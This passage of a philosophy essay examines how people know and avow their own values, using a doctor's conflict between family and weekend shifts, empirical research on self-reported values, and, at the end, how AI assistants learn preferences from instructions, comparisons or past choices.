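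Moran agrees with Reginster about this and denies that it was his diagnosis. He endorses Jane Heal's example of a man who faces a burdensome task and, to work out whether others can trust him this time, thinks about his shame at an earlier failure. That man observes himself in order to act responsibly, whereas the rakehell wants to use his shame as a reason to feel less ashamed. The rakehell's shame counts in his favour only while he really condemns what he did. Once he asks again whether he should feel so bad, he no longer wholly condemns it, and he loses the evidence he was relying on. A friend could reason from the man's shame to his decency without this difficulty, because the friend's reasoning wouldn't affect the shame.

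Ana could make the same mistake. After a run of extra shifts, she might comfort herself by thinking that she wouldn't feel so guilty if she didn't love her family. The inference is sound enough, and her sister could draw it too. But if Ana uses it to feel better about the next shift, she will lose her evidence that she loves them as her guilt fades. Moran's reply therefore identifies a real hazard in self-observation, but the hazard comes from using self-observation to excuse oneself. The patient in analysis does not face this hazard, because she is trying to understand her feeling.

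Corbí raises the most general objection. In *The Mud of Experience and Kinds of Awareness* (2007), he argues that much of what Moran describes as an interplay between deliberating and observing oneself takes place within deliberation. He thinks the purely theoretical attitude to oneself makes sense only in peculiar and often pathological situations. In a passage that Moran quotes, Corbí complains that Moran pictures people discovering their passions and then using willpower to counteract them. Corbí thinks some indirect ways of changing one's feelings belong to deliberation and matter to psychological health.

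Moran replies that he never gave willpower this role. Someone who thinks about a friend's manuscript and concludes that she doesn't want to tell him what a reader said about it makes no effort of will. Moran also accepts that a person may sensibly decide, as part of deliberating, to use indirect means, as people do when they quit smoking. But he says she then has to see whether those means work, as she would when trying to influence somebody else. Until she knows, she can't speak about her attitude with first-person authority.

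On Moran's reply, committing himself to his children doesn't yet entitle Martin to say that he values time with them. During his year of Saturdays at football matches, he has to wait for the results, as Cassam would also tell him. He can speak with authority about his decision to go to the matches, but not yet about whether he cares.

Moran also distinguishes taking a pill and waiting for it to work from letting a feeling carry you along until you see what sense it makes. The second is close to what Corbí calls receptive passivity, and Moran agrees with him that it requires active attention. Huck might have understood his reluctance to betray Jim by giving in to it in this way, instead of treating it as weakness. Corbí seems right about that, but he goes too far in confining the theoretical attitude mostly to pathological cases. Nothing was wrong with Woody when he inferred that he was fastidious,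 and Ana is healthy when she wonders whether her low mood comes from lack of sleep.

### Whether being unable to avow an attitude is a defect

*Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency* attributes to Moran the view that someone who lacked the capacity to avow her own states of mind would have "an ethically damaging defect". That is plausible for a person who lacked the capacity altogether, since she couldn't stand behind anything she said. It is less clear what is wrong with someone who can't avow one particular attitude.

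In *The Value of Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2021), Jongepier examines why transparency should matter. One proposal, which Jongepier calls teleological rationalism, connects transparency with flourishing as a rational agent. Two others, procedural and relational rationalism, connect it with knowing oneself without alienation. Jongepier argues that all three face serious problems and recommends paying less attention to the method by which people know themselves and more to the circumstances in which they gain or lose self-knowledge.

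Cases in this debate suggest that being able to avow an attitude guarantees neither health nor good values, and that a person can own an attitude without endorsing it. Mr. A can avow his sense of betrayal and is no better off for it. Doyle can't endorse the fear of flying but doesn't experience it as alien. Huck can't avow his concern for Jim, but he is a better person for having it than he would be if all his attitudes fitted his principles.

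Jongepier's earlier thesis, *The Circumstances of Self-Knowledge* (2017), opens with questions about when people know their own minds. Does someone know that she wants a divorce if she says so in a fit of anger? Does someone who has drunk too much know that he intends to be at work on time tomorrow? Both could be using the same method to know their minds as on any other day. The angry woman may even avow her desire, with plenty of reasons, and we would still advise her to ask herself again in the morning. This advice suits Ana too, whether she is thinking about what her children need or interpreting how she feels in the car park.

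But circumstances don't fully explain what is wrong with the patient in analysis. Even if she were calm, sober and well rested, her opinion of the boy would have no effect on her sense of betrayal. Her relation to this one feeling is defective because, if the feeling is unjustified, she can't correct it by thinking about him. The woman with the phobia has a similar defect, but it limits her self-knowledge less, since she always knows that she is afraid and that there is nothing to fear.

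Huck's inability to avow his concern for Jim is a defect of another kind. Because he can't say that Jim ought to be free, he can't defend his actions to anyone else, and he feels guilty for the best thing he has done. He also risks being ashamed of his concern for so long that he learns to suppress it. The concern itself isn't at fault, and would be worse if it followed his principles. But to avow it, he would have to change his mind about slavery, and no amount of evidence about his own feelings would give him a reason to do that unless he also thought about Jim.

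## What authority a sincere statement of values has

Unlike Huck, who could never have told anyone that he valued Jim's freedom, Ana can say plainly what she values. When she tells her partner, "You and the children matter more to me than my job," he has to decide how far to rely on her statement, given the ten years of rotas he remembers and the chance that the hospital will ring again on Friday.

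Winokur (2021) describes authority over one's own mind as the special deference that others owe a person, and tend to give her, when she says what she is thinking or feeling. The reasons for deferring vary, and not all of them apply to everything Ana said.

### Epistemic, practical and moral authority

A person has epistemic authority about something if she is better placed than others to know about it. Parrott's *Expressing First-Person Authority* gives the example of a driver who trusts a mechanic's opinion of the engine over a neighbour's. Both are honest, but the mechanic knows more. Ana has this kind of authority about her low spirits in the car park, because nobody else felt them.

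A baseball umpire has practical authority. Fans or a computer may be better placed to see where the ball went, but only the umpire's call makes the pitch a strike. Parrott thinks people have similar authority over attitudes that respond to their reasons, because only they can form or drop such an attitude by judging that they should.

This would explain why people treat a speaker as more than the best-informed witness to her own mind. A mechanic becomes more credible by citing more evidence. But if a man says he believes a colleague is out to get him, and supports this by citing his therapist's diagnosis of paranoia and his own furtive glances at work, Parrott thinks his listeners have less reason to defer to him about what he believes. Two mechanics can also be equal authorities on one engine, whereas a psychologist who knew Ana's mind as well as she does still couldn't make up her mind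 for her. Parrott uses these contrasts to motivate the theory, not to prove it.

The comparison with an umpire fits only part of what Ana said. She can decide what she will aim at from now on, but saying that she will enjoy her Saturdays at home doesn't make it true.

People may also have moral reasons to accept what someone says about herself, even if she doesn't know best. Talia Mae Bettcher developed this idea in work on transgender people's statements about their gender, as Turyn explains in *Gender and First-Person Authority*. In one of Bettcher's examples about other attitudes, Aaron sees Ben tapping his foot impatiently on a date. Aaron may ask whether Ben wants to go home, but if Ben says no, Aaron would wrong him by insisting that he does. In a worse case, an abusive man coerces his partner into confessing that she acted out of spite. Even if she did, he wrongs her by treating his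 own judgment of her motives as authoritative. Bettcher thinks both men try to settle something that the other person has the right to settle.

A person can have any one of these kinds of authority without the other two. Suppose a gambler has lied to his sister for years to get money from her. He knows better than she does when he craves a bet, but he can't remove the craving by deciding to, and she has heard him out so often that she no longer owes him another hearing. If he resolves to stop, he has practical authority over that resolution, though his sister can probably predict better than he can whether he will gamble next month. If Ana says that her family has come first for the past ten years, her partner may remember those years more accurately, and no decision of hers can change them, but he should still hear her out before he tells her she is wrong.

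It is harder to say whether he also has to believe her. As Turyn reads Bettcher, the duty is only to behave as if people's statements about themselves were true. Turyn objects that merely playing along also seems wrong. In one example, a woman uses a nonbinary acquaintance's pronouns all evening while believing the acquaintance is really a man.

A duty to believe seems too strong for statements of values. Bettcher allows that a very close friend may question whether someone really loves their sibling if that person's behaviour suggests otherwise. Woollard (2026), in *First-Person Authority over Gender*, argues that even authority over gender is not absolute. On this account, disputing someone's claim about their gender is nearly always wrong, partly because outsiders lack the detailed personal information they would need and would have to invade the person's privacy to get it. Ana's partner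 already has much of the relevant information, because she has shared her life with him.

*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* proposes a weaker duty, which suits Ana's partner better. Others may reject what a person says about their gender identity, but the person has a right to recognition once they can answer challenges to it. Applied to values, this would let Ana's partner say he doubts her, provided he listens to her answer. He would be playing along if he said nothing, booked a family weekend and privately expected her to cancel.

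### Four ways the statement can fail

Suppose Ana takes the next six Saturday shifts. Something has gone wrong with her statement, but her partner can't tell from the shifts alone what went wrong or whether he has anything to forgive.

She may have been insincere, perhaps because she wanted to end a quarrel. The shifts are weak evidence of this, since sincere people take shifts too. It would be better evidence if she had already agreed to them when she spoke, or if she told her sister that evening that she would have said anything to get some sleep. Her partner could then complain that she had deceived him. Parrott notes that a speaker who lies or misleads loses her entitlement to deference, so next time her partner may reasonably want more than her word.

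Or she may have believed what she said and been wrong. Like Martin, the executive in Helm's story, she would have mistaken her judgment that her family should come first for caring about them more. The best evidence would be how she felt when she made the statement and before then. If she had long been bored at home and eager to get to the ward, even on weekends when she was rested, her statement was probably false from the start. She hasn't deceived her partner, so he should tell her what he has noticed instead of accusing her. She can then withdraw the statement or try to change so that it becomes true.

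A third possibility is that she told the truth, committed herself, and then broke the commitment. As Bilgrami argued, a commitment can survive lapses, so her partner should look at whether she tries to do better after one. She might apologise before he mentions it, or swap the following Saturday with a colleague. *First-Personal Self-Knowledge* describes a growing consensus that people can be answerable for failing to bring their habits into line with such attitudes. So it makes sense for him to reproach her, and also to help her, perhaps by answering the phone himself on Fridays.

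She may instead have changed her mind, for example because two doctors left the hospital and she concluded that the ward had to come first for now. If so, her conduct should have matched her words for a time, and the reason for the change should have arisen after she spoke. Her explanation is also more credible if she gave it before taking the shift rather than after her partner found out. She needn't apologise for the original statement, which was neither a lie nor a mistake. But if he turned down a job in another city because of it, she owes him notice and perhaps more, since changing her mind doesn't by itself cancel a promise.

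When someone acts against a value she has stated, it can be very hard to tell whether she has broken a commitment or her statement was false when she made it. A woman might say she cares most about her family but keep taking Saturday shifts at the hospital instead of spending time with them. She may apologise every Sunday whether she does care most about them or only thinks she does. It would help to see what she did without the temptation. If the hospital stopped offering Saturday shifts for two months, she would probably be relieved if her family did matter most to her, but otherwise she might find a different reason to be out of the house.

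### A worked example

Before any of this happens, Ana's partner may want to predict whether she will refuse next Saturday's shift. His prediction depends on whether he thinks her statement only reveals her priorities or also affects what she does. The figures below are illustrative.

Before she speaks, he thinks there is a 50% chance that she puts her family first and a 50% chance that she puts work first. He expects her to refuse a Saturday shift 80% of the time if her family comes first, and 30% of the time if work does. His forecast that she will refuse is therefore:

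(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 55%

Then she makes her statement. He thinks there was a 90% chance that she would say this if her family came first, and a 60% chance if work did, since people who put work first often sincerely say otherwise. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that her family comes first:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.6)] = 60%

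His forecast that she will refuse becomes:

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 60%

It has risen by only five points, because he thought she would probably say it either way.

Now suppose that making the statement also changes her conduct, because she has given her word and would have to face him on Saturday night. Her chance of refusing rises to 90% if her family comes first, and to 50% if work does. The forecast is then:

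(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 74%

| | Statement as evidence only | Statement as evidence and commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that her family comes first, after she speaks | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that she refuses the shift | 60% | 74% |
| Chance that her family comes first, if she refuses | 80% | 73% |
| Chance that her family comes first, if she takes the shift | 30% | 23% |

The commitment makes her more likely to refuse the shift, but it doesn't make it more likely that her family already came first. Once she has made it, her partner learns less about her priorities if she refuses, because she may only be keeping her word. Taking the shift counts more heavily against her, because she does so despite having given her word.

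If he had heard about her priorities from a friend, and thought the friend's report equally good evidence, he should have forecast 60%. The other 14 points depend on Ana having told him herself. Both forecasts are consistent with Bayes's rule, but the lower one rests on the assumption that telling him has no effect on her. The actual effect might be small, or even negative if saying the words made her feel that she had done her duty.

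### Treating someone's words as symptoms

If Ana's partner treated everything she said only as evidence, he would face the problem Moran raised about the therapist's client, whose words were good evidence only when the client meant them. At some point a listener has to rely on the speaker's authority to speak her mind.

Moran supports this with a remark of Wittgenstein's about someone who says, "Judging from what I say, this is what I believe." Wittgenstein suggested that to make sense of this, we would have to imagine two people speaking through one mouth. Moran points out that one of them would still have to speak with authority, because she would be telling us how things seemed to her.

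Argument also depends on this authority. If Ana's partner gives her reasons to refuse the next shift, he assumes that her conclusion can settle what she intends to do. Otherwise criticising her reasoning would be pointless, and they would both have to wait and see what she did. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that believing a speaker differs from believing her statement, because a speaker who tells us something gives us a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Ana might well be hurt if her partner believed what she said only because last month's rota supported it.

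But this argument shows only that he can't treat everything she says as a symptom. He could take her word about politics, the best route to her mother's house and even what she has concluded about family life, and still treat "You matter more to me than my job" as mere evidence of how she feels. Moran's argument supports her authority over her conclusions, but not over feelings that may differ from them.

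This authority is open to doubt even where feelings aren't involved. Moran accepts that people can reach a conclusion without reflecting that they now believe it. In *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility* (2006), Moya replies that deliberation therefore can't fully explain how a person knows what she believes. *Elusive reasons* (2003) uses psychological research to raise a related problem, that people may form their own attitudes and still lack authority when they report them. Ana's partner has good reason to keep reasoning with her, but he can't infer from that how likely her statement is to be true.

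### Living up to what one says

In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, Victoria McGeer explains why people's statements about themselves might tend to come true. People could hardly deal with one another, she says, unless they learned to bring their words and deeds into line. When Ana says her family comes first, she commits herself to speaking and acting accordingly. If she then acts differently, she can retract what she said, apologise, explain, offer an excuse or change her behaviour. Her authority rests on her ability to do such things, so she can be wrong about herself without losing it.

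In *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?*, De Bruin and Strijbos (2019) call changing one's conduct to fit a statement "upward" self-regulation, and changing the statement to fit one's conduct "downward" self-regulation. They hold that people lose authority if they systematically fail to do either, and that they can lose it in one area and keep it in others. For example, Ana's partner might completely trust what she says about money but not trust what she says about Saturdays at all.

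In *Mind-making practices*, McGeer (2015) compares how we interpret each other to chess. If your opponent makes a move that seems nonsensical, you assume that one of you has made a mistake and needs correcting, rather than trying to work out what strange rules she is following. McGeer uses this idea to explain why people get angry with hypocrites. If a statement of values were only evidence of how someone will act, listeners would only need to revise their forecasts. Instead they blame the hypocrite, and such blame helps people live up to what they say.

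McGeer thinks people can use more than their reasons to do this. Moran thinks a person who manages an attitude from outside can't speak for it as her own. McGeer answers with the example of Farebrother, the vicar in George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Farebrother secretly loves Mary Garth, but has pleaded with her on behalf of Fred Vincy. When Fred is tempted back to gambling, Farebrother considers letting Fred ruin his chances with her. He doesn't trust himself to do the right thing, so he tells Fred about the temptation, which makes it harder to give in to. McGeer finds this admirable, and thinks Farebrother is exercising authority over his own mind. Similarly, Ana wouldn't lose authority by asking the ward manager to stop ringing her on Fridays.

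Another character, the banker Bulstrode, acts on his conclusions without such a struggle. But he has reasoned himself into dishonesty, convinced that he is serving God. McGeer concludes that a person may be deceiving himself when his feelings and conduct follow his reasoning easily.

The main problem for McGeer's view is that people can live up to a description of themselves that is false or bad. Suppose work did matter more to Ana when she spoke, and she then refuses every Saturday shift for a year. Her conduct now fits her statement, but the statement was false when she made it, and may still be false if she spends every Saturday thinking about the ward. De Bruin and Strijbos reply that authority depends mainly on whether people can align what they say with what they do, not on whether their account of past motives is accurate. This kind of authority may be enough for a partner who wants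 to know whether he can rely on her, but Ana also wants to know what she cares about.

People can also regulate themselves into ignoring feelings that were right. McGeer discusses American soldiers at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq who felt anxiety or revulsion but still tortured prisoners. Such people may treat their misgivings as a weakness to work around, as Huck did when he set off to report Jim. McGeer admits having no method for preventing this, but replies that these people fail at deciding what is right, not at regulating themselves.

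The reply is correct but incomplete, because someone who has decided badly may have no better evidence of it than the misgivings she is suppressing. McGeer accepts that a person may learn something from her persistent reluctance that she needs to consider when she deliberates. So Ana should think about why she finds it so hard to say no before she asks the ward manager to stop ringing.

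## How accurate people's reports of their values are

To decide how far Ana's statement should change his forecast, her partner had to guess how often people who say family comes first live that way. Psychologists have tried to measure how accurate such statements are by asking people what they value and comparing the answers with what those people do, what their friends say about them, or how happy they later are with their choices.

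### What the questionnaires measure

Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as abstract goals that guide a person in many situations. The theory originally had ten values and now has 19. They are arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Achievement, for instance, is opposite benevolence, which is concern for the people close to you. The theory appeals to survey researchers because it is broad, whereas surveys usually ask about religion, politics and work separately, which gives a piecemeal picture of what people care about (European Social Survey, 2023).

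The latest version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. For example, a description might be of someone who thinks it is important to look after her friends. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Researchers then usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each of her scores, because some people give high ratings to nearly everything. The result shows how much each value matters to her compared with the others.

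Ana wants a ranking too, but not one the questionnaire could give her. Her work as a doctor could reflect a desire for achievement, concern for strangers, or loyalty to the colleagues she would leave short-handed. Her scores might suggest that she cares more about helping people than about success, but she still wouldn't know whether her children or her patients come first.

People can also answer the questions in different ways. "How much is this person like you?" sounds like a request for an attribution, and Ana could answer by remembering how she has behaved. Or she could consider whether looking after people is important, decide that it obviously is, and give herself a 6. Her score wouldn't show which method she used, so a weak link between scores and conduct isn't by itself evidence against either deliberation or self-observation.

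### How well the scores predict conduct

Researchers usually express the link between people's reported values and their behavior as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in reported values account for about 9% of the differences in behavior.

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, reported three studies of common, recurring behaviours. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. This is discouraging for Ana's partner, who most wants to know about achievement and benevolence.

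Social pressure may be part of the explanation. Most people look after their relatives and work reasonably hard because others expect it of them, so those who care a great deal may behave much like those who care less. A research group at the University of Helsinki reports that people's values predict how altruistic their peers say they are and what they choose in economic games, but that conformity to social norms affects how strong these links are.

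A values questionnaire has the best chance of matching people's behaviour when researchers choose behaviours in advance to fit each value. Schwartz and Butenko (2014) did this in Russia in *Values and behavior*, and 18 of the 19 values correlated more strongly with the behaviour chosen for them than with any other. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) instead studied ordinary activities that nobody had chosen to fit the values. In their first study, 703 Polish adults said how often in the past year they had done each of 209 things, such as cooking a meal, buying a book or going to a casino. About two weeks later they filled in the values questionnaire.

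Most of the correlations were weak, even after the researchers allowed for age and gender. Some of the strongest were unsurprising. People who valued tradition were more likely to say a blessing at meals (0.36), and people who valued thinking for themselves bought more books (0.32). But nine of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of benevolence, weren't noticeably connected with any pattern of activities.

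For each value, Skimina and colleagues also averaged the ten strongest of its correlations with 209 activities. The averages ranged from 0.11 for caring about the people close to you to 0.27 for tradition and independent thought. These figures overstate the connection because they use only the strongest correlations. In a sample of this size, the ten largest would average about 0.09 even if a value had nothing to do with any of the activities, so 0.11 is hardly better than chance. But the list included very little about work or how people treat each other, where one would expect caring about the people close to you to affect conduct, so the low average doesn't show that this value makes no difference.

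In the second study, a phone app prompted 374 mostly young Poles seven times a day for a week. They wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, said whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important each of nine values had been to them at the time. The researchers analysed 9,416 chosen activities, focusing on those in which someone had rated a value as unusually important. Helping people they cared about was most often that value for cleaning and laundry (36% of cases) and for cooking (27%). For work, it was most often helping people they didn't know (36%), although the researchers suspected that some participants took this to mean doing what was expected of them.

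The two studies don't show whether real-time reports are more or less accurate than retrospective ones. People in the first reported their general values, people in the second reported what mattered to them at that moment, and the researchers didn't check whether one predicted the other. They also point out that an activity can bring a value to mind, as when praying in church makes someone think of her family. If the app prompted Ana on the ward, she would probably say that helping strangers mattered, and at dinner she would say that her children did. She might also struggle to say whether she had chosen a shift that she took because the hospital rang.

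More recent work suggests that the usual correlations between values and behavior hide a difference between people. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) tested a large and varied sample and found that the more highly people rated a value, the more closely it was linked to their behavior. A difference between two people's high ratings should therefore be a better guide to how they act than an equal difference between two low ratings.

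In most of these studies people reported their own conduct as well as their values, so a flattering self-image could distort both answers in the same direction. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017), in *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, reduced this problem by having 1,857 people in four countries rate a partner's behaviour as well as their own. They argue that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values that encourage an action and opposing values that discourage it. On this account, whether Ana refuses a shift would depend on how much she cares about the ward as well as how much she cares about her family, so a score for either alone should predict her refusals only loosely.

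An observational view can accommodate all of this, because it treats a report as a conclusion from incomplete evidence, and Cassam already holds that behaviour is a poor guide to values. The deliberative view implies that statements should predict conduct quite well if people make them true by living up to them. But this research measures how good a statement is as evidence, not its effect as a commitment, because the Polish participants in the first study signed their questionnaires with nicknames and nobody was going to hold them to their answers.

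A weak link between reported values and behaviour doesn't prove that the questionnaires are bad. O'Siochru, Blinkhorn and Lundie (2022), in *Issues of validity*, discuss whether a measure of values has to predict behaviour to be valid. Psychologists who insisted on a close match would be assuming that people always live up to their values, and Kloosterboer is surely right that people don't always do so.

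### What friends and partners can tell

Another way to check what people say they value is to ask those who know them. *A comparison of self-other agreement in personal values versus the Big Five* (Dobewall, Aavik and colleagues, 2014) compared people's accounts of themselves with other people's accounts of them. The typical correlation between the two was 0.47 for four broad groups of values, 0.50 for six groups specific to the participants' culture, and 0.51 for the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism. Others can apparently judge someone's values about as well as they can judge these traits.

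That agreement is surprising if values consist largely of private feelings, but it doesn't show that people's reports are accurate. Ana's partner might rate her as devoted to her family only because she has been telling him so for ten years. Or both of them might have noticed how happy she looks when the children run in. To help distinguish these possibilities, one could ask a colleague who has watched Ana closely at work but never heard her talk about what matters to her.

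A correlation of about 0.5 also leaves plenty of room for disagreement, and the psychologist Simine Vazire has tried to work out whom to believe. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she predicted that people would judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). She expected others to be more accurate on traits that are very good or very bad to have, because people have so much at stake in their opinion of themselves.

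In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire describes results that fit the second prediction. People's ratings of their own intelligence and looks were almost unrelated to reality. Some people underestimated themselves, so vanity doesn't fully explain the errors. Close friends and relatives often rated them even more generously, but still rated the cleverest people above the less clever ones. But Vazire advises trusting people's own reports of their mental and emotional lives.

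Vazire concludes in a report on the research that, over a range of traits, people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. Part of the evidence comes from *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008), which tested people's ratings of themselves and others' ratings of them against their daily behaviour. W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, an excerpt from a psychology textbook, describes a 1996 study in which acquaintances predicted people's behaviour better than the people themselves did in nearly every comparison, including how assertive they would be in the laboratory.

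Vazire studied traits rather than values, so applying the model to Ana takes some guesswork. Valuing her family involves feelings that only she has, but it is also something a mother badly wants to be true of herself. Her partner should therefore probably believe her when she says her spirits sank in the car park, but be more cautious when she says this shows how much she loves the children.

These findings support the observational view of how people know their characters, since we would expect them if everyone, including the person herself, had only partial evidence. They threaten the deliberative view less than they seem to. Nobody becomes intelligent by deciding to be, so people's poor judgment of their own intelligence is weak evidence about whether they know what they have resolved to care about. The findings bear more directly on Ana's claim that her family *has* come first for ten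 years, which is more like a claim about her character.

### What happens when people analyse their reasons

Psychologists can test deliberation by telling some people to use it. Timothy Wilson, an American psychologist, did this in a series of experiments on what happens when people think about why they like things. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students assessed college courses, and those who analysed their reasons made choices further from expert opinion.

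Expert opinion is a questionable standard for judging these reports, because a student who likes a jam that the experts despise hasn't made a mistake about what she likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used a standard that came from the participants. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters, including a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the women rated the posters and then, unexpectedly, could each choose one in private to take home.

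Of the 21 women who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 took an art poster. Only 14 of the 22 who had analysed them took an art poster, and the other eight took a humorous one. An experimenter rang the women, in most cases about 25 days later, and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied.

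Wilson and colleagues think the women wrote down whatever was easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is appealing about water lilies. The women then adopted the opinions that their reasons suggested, and the two matched very closely (0.93). Once the women had the posters on their walls, they stopped thinking about reasons and their usual tastes returned.

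This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the data. It implies that women who analysed their reasons and still took an art poster should have been perfectly happy with it, but on average they were less satisfied than the women who took one without doing so. The researchers warn that such comparisons are unreliable, because the women chose their own posters and some of the groups are tiny.

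The experiment as a whole is also small, with only 40 women reached by phone. The gap in satisfaction was about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a few minutes of writing, but with a sample this size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, so the result is best treated as suggestive.

The women's ratings matched the posters they took about equally well whether or not they had analysed their reasons. If the study holds up, the women who deliberated seem to have known what they liked at that moment, as Moran's deliberative view would predict, but the liking didn't last. That might not matter much for a belief or a decision about lunch, but a preference has to last longer than a month to count as a value.

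However, this result doesn't clearly support inferentialism. The women were asked to describe *why* they liked or disliked each poster, which they could take as a request for the causes of their feelings. Lawlor's Katherine also looks for causes when she asks why she keeps coming back to the memory of a newborn. Wilson thinks people often don't know such causes, so they name plausible ones and are misled by them. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't seem to disrupt attitudes in the same way. This favours the proposals by Ashwell and Webber, in which people notice how things strike them, over any method that begins by asking for explanations.

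Katherine spends months on her question and tests her answer as she goes, which might protect her. Wilson and colleagues accept that a longer and deeper analysis could work better, but they mention another study in which analysing reasons on four occasions changed attitudes about as much as doing it once. Knowledge may help more, since the loss of satisfaction was greatest among women who had taken few art courses and small among those who had taken more. Ana knows her family and her ward very well, so she may be less easily led astray by the first reasons that occur to her. Still, "the children are small and they need me" is easy to say, while whatever absorbs her about the ward may be hard to put into words. When she sits down to write on a Sunday, she could well give too much weight to the reason that is easier to state.

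### Separating the possible explanations

When people don't act on the values they report, their reports may be false, or they may be weak-willed. Their situation may also push them all towards the same behaviour, or the researchers may have measured something badly. A single correlation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better study might follow several hundred hospital doctors with children for six months and compare what they say about family and work with the weekend shifts they take.

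Poor measurement is the easiest of these to deal with. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, and researchers can correct for this if they know how reliable each measure is, on a scale from 0 to 1:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of reports × reliability of conduct measure)

In the Polish study, the questions about caring for people close to you had a reliability of 0.76. If a month of shifts had a reliability of 0.5 as a measure of how a doctor generally behaves, and the observed correlation were 0.25, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be 0.25 ÷ √(0.76 × 0.5), or about 0.41. The researchers should also count shifts over the whole six months to measure conduct more reliably. But neither the correction nor the extra shifts would help if the questions were about the wrong thing, so the researchers would have to ask directly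 about family and work.

The hospital could test how much the situation matters by varying the pressure on doctors. In some weeks, chosen at random, a manager would phone doctors individually to ask them to take open shifts. In the other weeks, the hospital would only post a list of the shifts. If nearly every doctor agrees when the manager calls, but those who said they put family first don't sign up from the list, their reports were informative and the phone calls had obscured this.

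Weak will shows up in the gap between what a doctor plans and what she does. The researchers could ask her on Wednesday whether she intends to work on Saturday, and how firmly. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that strong intentions are more stable and predict behaviour better than weak ones. The researchers could also offer some doctors, again chosen at random, a free chance to block out their Saturdays a month ahead. A doctor who accepts gladly and then stays at home had probably been giving in to temptation when she worked Saturdays. A doctor who says her family comes first, but sees no need to block out any Saturdays and keeps picking shifts, has more likely misreported her priorities. Phone prompts at home and on the ward would help confirm this, since a doctor who is bored at home every Saturday may be keeping a resolution without caring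 much about the family time it protects.

The same study could compare deliberation with self-observation. Before stating their priorities, a third of the doctors would think about what deserves to come first in their lives. Another third would spend two weeks noting what they did, felt and daydreamed about, and the rest would answer without preparing. Half of each group would then tell their partners what they had said, and the other half would tell only the researchers. If the doctors who kept notes gave the best account of the previous year's shifts and of how they felt at home, self-observation would be the better way to find out what they already valued. If those who deliberated and told their partners then changed their conduct most, and still felt at ease with the change six months later, deliberation would have given them something that note-taking could not.

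## Whether AI learns more from people's words or their choices

Suppose the hospital gives each doctor an AI assistant that accepts or declines extra shifts on the doctor's behalf. Ana could write instructions for it. She could compare pairs of sample rotas and pick the one she prefers from each pair. Or she could let the assistant infer what she wants from ten years of old rotas. Developers use versions of all three methods, and each relies on a different assumption about how well people know themselves.

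### Instructions, comparisons and observation

Many AI services invite users to describe how they want the system to behave. This works only if people know in general what they want and can say it clearly enough for the system to apply it to cases they haven't thought about.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, without having to explain why. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then use its scores as the reward when they train the chatbot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice, how strong the preference was, or whether the person was expressing a personal taste or a view about what would be good for everyone. For example, Ana might pick a rota because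 it leaves Thursdays free for her daughter's concerts, or because it has fewer night shifts.

Learning people's values from their behaviour doesn't require them to know what they value. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers look for goals that a person's behaviour would achieve in the best, or nearly the best, way. The method does assume that people mostly act in ways that serve their goals.

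Economists call the preferences that people report "stated preferences" and those inferred from their choices "revealed preferences". *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) summarises the well-known weaknesses of both. People may not report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can affect their answers. They also choose with limited time, knowledge and rationality, so their choices are an imperfect guide too.

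### An experiment with lotteries

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI can act for people better with their instructions or with their past choices. They analysed data from 267 adults in the United States, after excluding 29 others whose instructions were uninformative or included pasted text.

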